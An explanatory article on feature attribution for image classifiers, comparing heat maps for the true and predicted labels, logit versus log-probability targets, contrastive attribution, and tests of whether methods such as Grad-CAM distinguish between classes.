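# Attribution for the true label and for the predicted label: how they differ and what each explains

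## What an attribution is and where the label enters

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a machine-learning model's output by dividing one number the model computes among the things that contributed to it. These can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, units inside the network or training examples. A classifier computes a score for every class it can recognise, so anyone who wants an attribution must first choose which score to explain. People commonly choose the score of either the class the model ranks highest or the correct class. When the model is wrong, these are the scores of different classes, so their attributions explain different things.

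In a tutorial from OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained neural networks, a small classifier mistakes a golden retriever for a Labrador retriever, giving Labrador a probability of 0.57 and golden retriever 0.30. The photograph comes from ImageWoof, a ten-breed subset of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Someone looking into the mistake may ask which parts of the photograph pushed Labrador to the top. They may also ask why the evidence for golden retriever in the picture was not enough. The tutorial has a heat map for each breed, and both centre on the dog's face. In another of its pictures, which shows a Samoyed in a crib, the classifier gives Samoyed 0.43 and crib 0.39, and the two maps mark clearly different areas.

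### Scores, labels and the loss

For an input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes $C$ raw scores, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest logit, and also the highest probability, since softmax keeps the order. The true label $y$ is the class the dataset records as correct, though the people who labelled the data can be mistaken. The loss is the penalty for a prediction given the true label, here $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true label. The loss is zero when $p_y$ is one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

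For the retriever, the loss is $-\ln 0.30$, or about 1.20. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the softmax denominator, so the Labrador logit is higher than the retriever logit by $\ln(0.57/0.30)$, or about 0.64.

### From one number to an attribution

The target $F(x)$ is the one number to explain. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take $F$ in classification to be the logit of a chosen class $c$.

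The simplest method is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the target rises as feature $i$ increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass computes it for every pixel. The gradient is a slope, not the feature's share of the score, so it is close to zero wherever the score has levelled off, even if the feature contributed a lot to raising it. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial F/\partial x_i$. These products add up to the score, apart from any constant term, when the score is linear, but generally not for a deep network.

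Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, repairs the sum. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no useful information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The choice of baseline needs care. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, a manual page for the Alibi library, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes night photographs from day photographs. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, although the classifier probably relies on the darkness.

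Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each map a weight by averaging the gradient of the class's logit over the map's $Z$ positions. They then add up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

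ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want only the regions that raise the score of class $c$, and they expect the negative regions to belong to other classes. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software enlarges to the size of the image. The values in the grid do not add up to the logit.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the $d$ features are the players, $N$ is the set of all of them, and $v(S)$ is the target when only the features in the set $S$ are present and reference values stand in for the rest. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the target changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders:

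$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation requires $2^d$ values of $v$. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible with more than 20 features, so for most models the software uses a sample.

A deletion test removes a feature or covers a patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the target output falls. Selvaraju and colleagues used the patch version, known as occlusion, as their reference for whether a heat map is faithful to the model. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps. This is weak agreement, though better than that of the three older methods in the comparison.

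Each of these methods uses $F$ or $z_c$, so someone must choose the class before computing an attribution. We can show the effect of this choice by extending a toy example from Sarpong and Commey, who use the score $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ to show how attributions depend on the chosen reference. If that score is the logit of class A, the true label, and we add a class B with the logit $1.5x_1$, the model predicts B, by 1.5 to 1. With zero as the baseline and reference value, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as follows.

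| Method | Target: class A (true label) | Target: class B (predicted label) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) |
| Deleting one feature | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) |

Grad-CAM is absent because the toy model has no feature maps. The methods disagree about class A because neither feature contributes to its score without the other. Some methods split the contribution between the features, and others attribute all of it to each. The difference between the columns is larger. The feature $x_2$ counts as much as $x_1$ toward the score of A and not at all toward the score of B, so someone who saw only the predicted-label attribution might wrongly conclude that the model ignores $x_2$.

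### The label as an index

The network computes $C$ class scores, the logits, from the pixels without using the true label. Deleting the retriever photograph's label, or changing it to "teapot", would not change the scores. The label is used only afterwards, as an index that selects $z_y$ from the list. Labels did shape the network's weights during training, through the loss, but those weights are fixed by the time anyone explains a prediction. A true-label attribution is therefore an ordinary attribution of one class score, for the class recorded in the dataset. If that record is wrong, the method explains the score of the wrong class.

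Unlike a predicted-label attribution, a true-label attribution requires the true label, which is seldom available when a model is in everyday use. It also requires the correct class to be among the model's outputs. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* includes a picture of an octopus that VGG-16 classifies as an eel with a probability of 70%, along with heat maps for the eel score. ImageNet's thousand classes do not include the octopus, so the network has no octopus score for a true-label attribution to explain.

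When the prediction is right, $z_y$ and $z_{\hat{y}}$ are the same number, so any method with the same settings (and the same random seed, if it samples) returns the same attribution for both. The choice between the two labels therefore matters only for misclassified examples, whose share of the data is the error rate. Selvaraju and colleagues report that VGG-16's top class is wrong for 30.38% of ImageNet's validation images, so the choice makes no difference for about seven images in ten. In an undertrained model, whose training stopped before it had learned its task, the choice can matter for most of the data. This equality applies only to class scores. Even when the prediction is right, the loss is a different quantity from the class score, and the difference between the predicted and true scores is zero.

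The error rate is an upper limit on how often the attributions for the true and predicted labels differ. Even when the labels differ, the attributions differ only if the method is class-sensitive, meaning that its attribution changes when the user chooses another class. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produces nearly identical maps for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on 43 crowd workers, using photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each worker saw a map made for one of the two and had to name that object. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing between two options, and 61.23% of the time when the map combined it with Grad-CAM. With a method that fails this test, switching from the predicted to the true label makes little visible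 difference.

### What software does when the user names no class

Captum's *FAQ* explains that users of this library for PyTorch models must pass a target when a classifier has one output per class. The target is either a single class for the whole batch or a list with one class per example. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page adds that if the user leaves out the target, the library assumes that the model returns a single number. Alibi also requires a target for classifiers with one output per class, unless the user supplies a function that selects the output. Seldon lists the true class and the predicted class as the two options and recommends neither.

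Libraries for Grad-CAM tend to use the predicted label when the user doesn't specify one. According to a code comment in pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the library explains the highest-scoring category if it is given no targets. The worked example in Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* has the same default, as do ELI5 and AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite imagery. SHAP, a library for Shapley values, has an explainer for neural networks that instead explains every output, unless the user limits it to a number of top outputs. A short list of top outputs can easily omit the true label on exactly the examples where it matters.

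None of the defaults here selects the true label, which is reasonable because the library has no access to it. But Captum's list of classes can hold either the dataset's labels or the model's predictions. Two people can run the same code with only that argument changed, get identical maps for every correct prediction and different maps for the errors, and never notice why. The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose begins with the model and the exact output being explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss. If the sample includes misclassified examples, the report should also state how the class was chosen.

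The OpenVINO tutorial makes a map for every class above a probability threshold. For eight confident mistakes it sets the threshold at 0.60, which excludes the true label every time. In one of them, the network classifies a Rhodesian ridgeback as a dalmatian with a probability of 0.98, apparently because shadows had made a pattern on its coat. The tutorial concludes from maps like these that the network is well trained and errs only because of awkward shooting conditions and crowded pictures. Maps for the predicted label alone are weak evidence for this, because a network that had never learned what a ridgeback looks like could produce the same dalmatian map.

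The word "loss" also causes confusion. *Saliency Maps* introduces the plain gradient method as "the gradient of the loss function for the class we are interested in", but its recipe differentiates the class score. In the code of AiTLAS, the variable `loss` holds the sum of the selected class scores, with no penalty or true label involved. The gradients of the loss and of a class score are not interchangeable, because the loss depends on the scores of all the classes through the softmax. In the toy model, the gradient of A's logit is $(1, 1)$, while the gradient of the loss with A as the true label is about $(0.31, -0.62)$. Raising $x_2$ raises A's logit and lowers the loss, but raising $x_1$ raises both, because B's logit then rises faster than A's.

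## Choosing the quantity to attribute

When a classifier is wrong, the attribution target can be the logit of the predicted label, the logit of the true label, the difference between those logits, or the log probability of either label. The same feature can receive a large positive value with one target, a large negative value with another and zero with a third.

An invented classifier labels photographs as wolf, husky or fox using three features: snow in the background, the muzzle and the ears. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of the three. A photograph of a husky in the snow has all three features, so each feature's contribution to a logit equals its weight.

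| Class | Snow | Muzzle | Ears | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (predicted label) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.766 |
| Husky (true label) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.171 |
| Fox | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.063 |

Every logit is a plain sum, so with a baseline of zero, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and deletion all give the contributions in the table. Since the method doesn't affect logit attributions here, we can look at the choice of target alone.

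### The two logits and their difference

The wolf row of the table is the attribution for the predicted label, and snow contributes 2.5 of its 4.5 points. The husky row is the attribution for the true label, and snow contributes none of its 3 points.

Both attributions are correct, but both can mislead someone trying to understand the mistake. The muzzle has a large positive value for wolf, but it adds even more to the husky logit, so removing it would increase wolf's lead from 1.5 to 2. Snow has a value of zero for husky, so the true-label attribution doesn't show that snow affects the prediction. Without the snow, the wolf logit would drop to 2.0, below the husky logit of 3.0, and the model would predict husky.

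Contrastive attribution takes the lead itself as the target:

$$z_{\hat{y}} - z_y = 4.5 - 3.0 = \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{snow}} \underbrace{-\,0.5}_{\text{muzzle}} \underbrace{-\,0.5}_{\text{ears}}$$

Snow is the only feature that favours wolf over husky. Its contribution is larger than wolf's lead, so removing it puts husky ahead.

The difference alone doesn't show how much a feature contributes to each logit. The muzzle's −0.5 comes from 1.5 points for wolf and 2 for husky, but a feature with 0 points for wolf and 0.5 for husky would get the same value. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore report the contribution to each logit next to the difference. They study a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and their features are ten "concepts" for each class. These concepts are directions in the network's penultimate layer that an algorithm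 extracts from the layer's activations. They often correspond to something recognisable in the pictures. The paper applies integrated gradients to the difference between two logits, with the absence of all concepts as the baseline.

One pair that Visser and colleagues compared is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. Several important concepts raised both logits by large amounts, apparently because they stood for features that hounds or dogs share, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between the logits. One of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. The network confuses the beagle less with the Rhodesian ridgeback, and in that comparison more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while barely affecting the other. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network confuses the beagle and the foxhound more because it has fewer concepts that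 distinguish them.

Visser and colleagues also checked the rankings by deleting concepts, using 202 pairs of classes. Deleting the contrastive ranking's top two concepts changed the difference more than deleting random ones. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. The ten concepts reproduce the layer only approximately, so the researchers trust the order and signs of the values more than their sizes.

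### Where the contrastive question comes from

A contrastive attribution is a numerical answer to a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" Philosophers and psychologists studied such questions well before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) credits the question to Hilton (1988), and the terms "fact" for P and "foil" for Q to the philosopher Peter Lipton (1990). In its example, Elmo drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but we need to know that he hates tea to explain why he drank water rather than tea.

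Lipton also proposed a test for good answers, the Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes in full. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A beak, feathers and wings therefore don't explain well why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie, since magpies have them too. In the husky photograph, snow meets the condition because it raises the wolf's score and adds nothing to the husky's, while the muzzle fails it. The parallel isn't exact, because Lipton compares the histories of two events and a classifier computes both scores from one picture. But the condition still explains why a list of everything that raised the wolf's score is a poor answer to someone who can see that the animal is a husky.

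Choosing the foil is hard in general, and people often leave it unstated. Someone who asks why a bird is a crow is more likely to mean "rather than a magpie" than "rather than an emu". The choice is much easier for a misclassified example with a reliable label, because the true label is the obvious foil.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applies the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a class score back through the network by fixed rules instead of ordinary gradients. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, plain LRP produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. The contrastive zebra map highlighted only the zebra. According to the paper, contrastive maps always differ between classes but aren't always meaningful to a human viewer.

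*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM, which it treats as a technique for "Why P?", to the question "Why P, rather than Q?". A year later, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) brought out the geometry. Many classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each logit as $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ from an internal vector $h$ that describes the input. The difference between two logits is then

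$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

The vector $h$ may have hundreds of dimensions, but only its component along $w_a - w_b$ affects the choice between the two classes. The rest of $h$ can raise both scores, but only by the same amount.

### Log-probabilities

The logit difference compares a class with one rival. The log-probability compares it with all the classes at once. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

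$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

To differentiate the last term, divide the gradient of the sum, $\sum_k e^{z_k}\nabla z_k$, by the sum itself. Each ratio $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the probability $p_k$, so

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. A feature gets a positive value only if it raises the logit of class $c$ by more than this average.

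For snow in the example, the average is $0.766 \times 2.5 + 0.171 \times 0 + 0.063 \times 0.5$, or about 1.95. The averages for the muzzle and the ears are about 1.52 and 0.62. Subtracting each feature's average from its contribution to each logit gives these attributions.

| Target | Snow | Muzzle | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of wolf | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Log-probability of husky | −1.95 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
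| The first minus the second | 2.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Snow contributes nothing to the husky logit, but it has by far the largest effect on the husky's log-probability, which it lowers by raising the wolf's score. When the snow is removed, the husky's probability rises from 0.17 to 0.63 while its logit stays at 3.0. Attributing the true label's logit therefore shows which features count as evidence for the true class. Attributing its log-probability (the loss with its sign reversed) also shows which features count against that class by raising the scores of other classes.

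The last row of the table equals the attribution of the logit difference because the softmax denominator cancels, as it did for the two retrievers:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

The values in the table come from gradient times input. Log-probabilities aren't linear in the features, so other methods give different values. Integrated gradients gives −1.49, 0.54 and 0.28 for the husky's log-probability. These add up to −0.67, the change in log-probability from an input with no features, where each class has a probability of one third, to the photograph. For wolf, it gives 1.01, 0.04 and −0.22. The muzzle's small value for wolf has the opposite sign from the one in the table, but subtracting the husky's values from the wolf's still gives 2.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

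Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), arrive at almost the same quantity from the contrastive question. They discuss three ways of choosing the foil when there are many classes. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the other classes' attributions, and so gives a class the model has almost ruled out as much weight as the closest competitor. Max contrast subtracts only the attribution of the highest-scoring other class and ignores the rest. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts all of them in proportion to their probabilities. We can rewrite the log-probability gradient to show the connection:

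$$\nabla \log p_c = (1-p_c)\Big[\nabla z_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast. For husky, the weights are 0.92 for wolf and 0.08 for fox, so the result is close to husky minus wolf. Max contrast is exactly husky minus wolf here, because when an example is misclassified, the predicted label always scores highest among the alternatives to the true label. But for the predicted label, max contrast subtracts the runner-up, so it leaves out the true label if that label ranks third or lower.

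The gradient of the probability is $p_c \nabla \log p_c$, so it also points in the same direction. At a given input, heat maps for $p_c$, $\log p_c$ and the weighted contrast differ only by a positive factor, which disappears when the software rescales the maps for display. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared the first two and could barely see a difference with Grad-CAM. They did see one with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, because the factor $p_c$ changes along the path and so doesn't cancel.

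With only two classes, $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes simpler still:

$$\nabla \log p_a = p_b\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b), \qquad \nabla \log p_b = -p_a\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b)$$

The two gradients point in opposite directions. If we drop the fox from the example, the probabilities become 0.82 for wolf and 0.18 for husky, and the attributions are (0.46, −0.09, −0.09) for wolf and (−2.04, 0.41, 0.41) for husky. After rescaling, these are mirror images, so someone who has computed one learns nothing new from the other. The logit attributions of the two classes are not mirror images, even here. Wang and Wang point out that many two-class models have a single output, whose weights are equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in a softmax model. Attributing one of the two softmax logits therefore gives a different kind of explanation from attributing the single output,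 although the classifiers are effectively the same.

Something similar happens in larger models when two classes take most of the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They chose pictures whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the top two classes differed mainly in intensity, while the weighted-contrast maps were almost complementary.

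### When subtracting two maps gives the right answer

Someone who already has a wolf map and a husky map may want to subtract one from the other instead of running the method again. This works if the method is linear in its target, meaning that for any two targets $F$ and $G$

$$A(F - G) = A(F) - A(G)$$

where $A$ stands for the method at a fixed input. Gradients have this property, and so does gradient times input. Deletion has it because it only subtracts one output from another. Integrated gradients has it if both maps use the same baseline and path. For Shapley values, linearity is one of the four axioms that define them, as Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out. If the software estimates the Shapley values from samples, both maps need the same samples, or the difference will include sampling noise.

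When the equality fails, the cause is usually processing after the attribution. Suppose the software rescales each logit attribution so that its largest value is 1. Wolf becomes (1, 0.6, 0.2), husky becomes (0, 1, 0.5), and the subtraction gives (1, −0.4, −0.3). The correct difference, rescaled in the same way, is (1, −0.2, −0.2). Rescaling before subtracting therefore doubles the muzzle's apparent importance relative to snow and makes the muzzle look more important than the ears, although the two are equal.

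ReLU distorts the difference more. It sets negative values to zero, so the log-probability attributions become (0.55, 0, 0) for wolf and (0, 0.48, 0.38) for husky. Snow's value in the difference falls from 2.5 to 0.55, because most of it came from a negative value in the husky attribution. Taking absolute values is even worse, because it turns snow's −1.95 for husky into +1.95, and the subtraction then gives about −1.4, as if snow had favoured the husky.

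To build contrastive versions of existing methods, Eriksson and colleagues removed the final ReLU from Grad-CAM and its variant XGradCAM, and the absolute values from FullGrad, a method that includes the gradients of the network's constant terms. Without the ReLU, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps in their examples had much larger negative areas than positive ones, and the standard version discards those negative areas. The FullGrad maps were entirely negative, and they could show a contrast only after normalising the maps, which required an assumption about where zero should lie.

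Absolute values can still be useful. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that all three gradient-based methods they tested located a known cause better when the sign was ignored. But ReLU, absolute values or rescaling should be applied only once, to the result of subtracting the raw attributions.

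### The dispute over logits and probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether to attribute a logit or a probability, and much published work doesn't mention the choice. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM with logits, but Lerma and Lucas found an implementation that uses probabilities. Wang and Wang note that integrated gradients began as a method for explaining probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax layer, so people who use tools such as Captum often explain logits without realising it.

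The main argument against using logits is that adding the same amount $t$ to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by $e^t$. The amount can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every class.

Suppose we add 3 to the weight of snow for all three classes. The logits become 7.5, 6.0 and 5.0, and the probabilities are still 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063. The new model gives the same probabilities as the original for every photograph. But the attribution of the husky logit has changed from (0, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so snow now looks like the best evidence that the animal is a husky. The log-probability attributions and the logit difference haven't changed.

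Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem in VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all the channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same. Grad-CAM maps made from the logits moved to the top-left corner of the image, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze", while maps made from the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

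This proves that a logit map can misidentify what drives a prediction, and that nobody could detect the problem from the model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, since Lerma and Lucas built the term by hand. They think training could conceivably produce something similar by accident, but their experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

Wang and Wang give an example in which an unaltered network misclassifies a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and albatross 0.221. They blurred the areas with negative values in the Grad-CAM map for albatross, which should have raised the probability of albatross. That probability fell below 0.05, because most of the bird supports both classes and supports fulmar more. When they blurred the negative areas of the weighted-contrast map instead, the probability of albatross rose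 to 0.835.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this more broadly in their reproduction. In one experiment with nine networks, they slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet images in the direction indicated by each attribution for the correct class. Following the logit gradient or the mean contrast raised the correct class's logit, while following the weighted or max contrast raised its probability. This is expected, because a gradient gives the direction that increases its target. But accuracy rose with the probability, so a change that raises the true label's logit doesn't reliably correct a mistake.

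In another experiment they kept only the areas with positive values for a class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two. With Grad-CAM, the second-ranked class's average share was 0.288 before blurring, 0.461 with the logit map and 0.759 with the weighted map. Other ways of masking gave similar results. The weighted map's advantage is large, but the test's design favours contrastive maps, because a class's share of the top two depends only on the difference between their logits. The weighted map comes close to explaining that difference, and the logit map doesn't explain it.

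One argument for using logits is that the log-probability gradient vanishes for very confident predictions, because its factor $(1-p_c)$ goes to zero as $p_c$ approaches one. Cai shows an axolotl that a ResNet-18 recognises with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM finds the animal if the target is the logit but fails if it is the probability. Rescaling the map would solve this in exact arithmetic. But in single precision, which networks commonly use, such a probability rounds to one, so there is no accurate gradient to rescale.

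When the model is confidently wrong, the gradient for the predicted label can vanish whether the target is the probability or its logarithm. The true label of a misclassified example has a probability of at most one half, so the factor $(1-p_y)$ is at least one half and the gradient of the log-probability stays usable. The gradient of the plain probability has an extra factor $p_y$, which may be tiny. The log-probability is therefore the safer of the two targets for confident errors.

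Cai's remedy is to attribute the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This works for the axolotl and for a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, in which the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the boxer. But the sum still contains a raw logit, so the common shift still affects it. In the husky example, snow's value for the true label is −1.95 with this target, and adding 3 to the weight of snow for every class changes it to 1.05.

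Attributing the raw logit also makes maps of errors harder to interpret. Cai recommends the predicted label as the target, since using the true label would mix the model's accuracy into a test of the explanation. One of Cai's maps highlights the tail of a tiger shark that the network misclassified as a hammerhead, and Cai suggests that the two sharks' tails look alike to the model. They may, but the map could also highlight a tail that raised both logits equally. Attributing the difference between the two logits would show whether the tail favoured hammerhead over tiger shark.

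Yang and colleagues compared attributions for logits and probabilities by training networks to assign a chosen class to any image containing a planted trigger, such as a faint watermark. They knew a correct attribution for that class should highlight the trigger, so they checked whether each method found it. Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities, integrated-gradients methods did better with logits, and results for plain gradients varied between datasets. The difference between using logits and using probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew.

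Lerma and Lucas recommend nearly the opposite. They generally favour probabilities, particularly for integrated gradients, but accept logits for Grad-CAM because the gradients of probabilities can vanish. The two results are compatible, since Lerma and Lucas argue from robustness to a shift common to all logits, while Yang and colleagues measure how well a map locates a trigger. A trigger that pushes the network towards one class is probably a poor test of what happens when a feature raises many logits together.

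Whether that shared part belongs in an explanation depends on what the user wants to know. It should stay if the user wants to find everything in the picture that the network treats as dog-like, and the logit is then the natural target. To explain why the network chose one breed over another, the shared part should be removed. The difference between the predicted and true logits does this, because a shift common to both cancels. The difference also doesn't pass through softmax, so a confident prediction doesn't shrink its gradient. However, it covers only two classes. When the probability is spread over many, as it often is early in training, the log-probability of the true label better explains what kept that class's probability low.

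## Comparing the two attributions when an image classifier is wrong

To find out why a network misclassified a photograph, we can compare a heat map for the label it predicted with one for the true label. We first check that the attribution method gives different maps for different classes when it should. We then draw both maps on the same scale and show the contrastive map beside them. Finally, we delete the regions with the highest contrastive values to see whether the prediction changes.

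The first step matters because the maps can match for two reasons. The network may have used the same part of the picture for both classes, or the method may return much the same map for every class.

### Checking that the method responds to the class

Guided backpropagation is the best-known method that fails to distinguish between classes. It highlights both animals in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, whichever class the user selects.

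The likely cause is how guided backpropagation treats negative gradients. An ordinary gradient is positive at units that raise the class score and negative at units that lower it. Much of the difference between two classes lies in these signs, because a unit that raises the cat score often lowers the dog score. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, and the positive ones that remain spread over everything that activated the units below.

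A small invented network shows how quickly the difference between the classes can disappear. The image has two regions, one with the cat and one with the dog. It passes through two layers of two units each. In both layers, the first unit adds its first input to 0.8 times its second, and the second unit adds 0.8 times its first input to its second. The cat logit is the top layer's first unit minus its second, and the dog logit is the reverse. All the units are active. Here are the signals at each stage on the way back to the image.

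| Stage | Gradient, cat | Gradient, dog | Guided, cat | Guided, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top units | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Lower units | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) |
| Image regions | (0.04, −0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | (1.64, 1.60) | (1.60, 1.64) |

The two gradient maps remain exact opposites. In the guided maps, both regions have nearly the same value for both classes, with a remaining difference of only 2.5%. The gradient distinguishes the classes because its positive and negative signals cancel whatever the two regions share. Without the negative signals, the shared part is not canceled and grows with every further layer.

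Grad-CAM keeps the signs until its final step, and on the cat-and-dog photograph it marks the right animal for each class. But it doesn't always do so well. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four of its variants by measuring how far the maps for two classes overlap. For each image, they made a map for the network's first choice and another for its second choice. They kept the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and calculated the proportion that the two selections had in common:

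$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two selections and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. For each combination of network and dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network had classified correctly, so its second choice was always a wrong class. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests whether a set of values tends to lie below a threshold, in this case an overlap of 50%. A method passed if the p-value was below 0.05. For networks trained on ImageNet, the p-values were as follows.

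| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Its p-values of 1 on ResNet and VGG mean that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, so the maps for a right class and a wrong class usually shared most of their highest-valued pixels. One of the paper's figures shows almost identical Grad-CAM maps for two labels of the same image.

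The threshold is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, so a method can pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance. But the test uses only a small part of each map. ResNet-50's last layer has a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the usual size, so 5% of the pixels is equivalent to about two and a half cells. Two maps with the same peak can therefore fail even if they differ everywhere else.

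A high overlap doesn't always mean the method is flawed, either. The paper's examples of first and second choices include a green lizard and an American chameleon, and a valley and a cliff. A network could easily use the same pixels for both classes in such a pair. A fairer test uses photographs containing two unrelated objects, such as the cat and the dog, and covers each object in turn. If covering the cat lowers mainly the cat score and covering the dog lowers mainly the dog score, the two classes depend on different regions, and a method that returns the same map for both has failed.

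The result can also depend on which layer the map comes from. When Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution of DenseNet-201, all six methods passed, but only ScoreCAM and CASE passed when they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier. The researchers point out that fewer than 20 channels of the convolution are active for a typical class, compared with roughly a thousand in the normalisation layer, and suggest that a few selective channels keep the classes apart. There may be a simpler reason, since that convolution has only 32 output channels in the standard DenseNet-201, while the classifier receives 1,920. A map from the convolution can therefore pass the test while leaving out most of the evidence behind the score.

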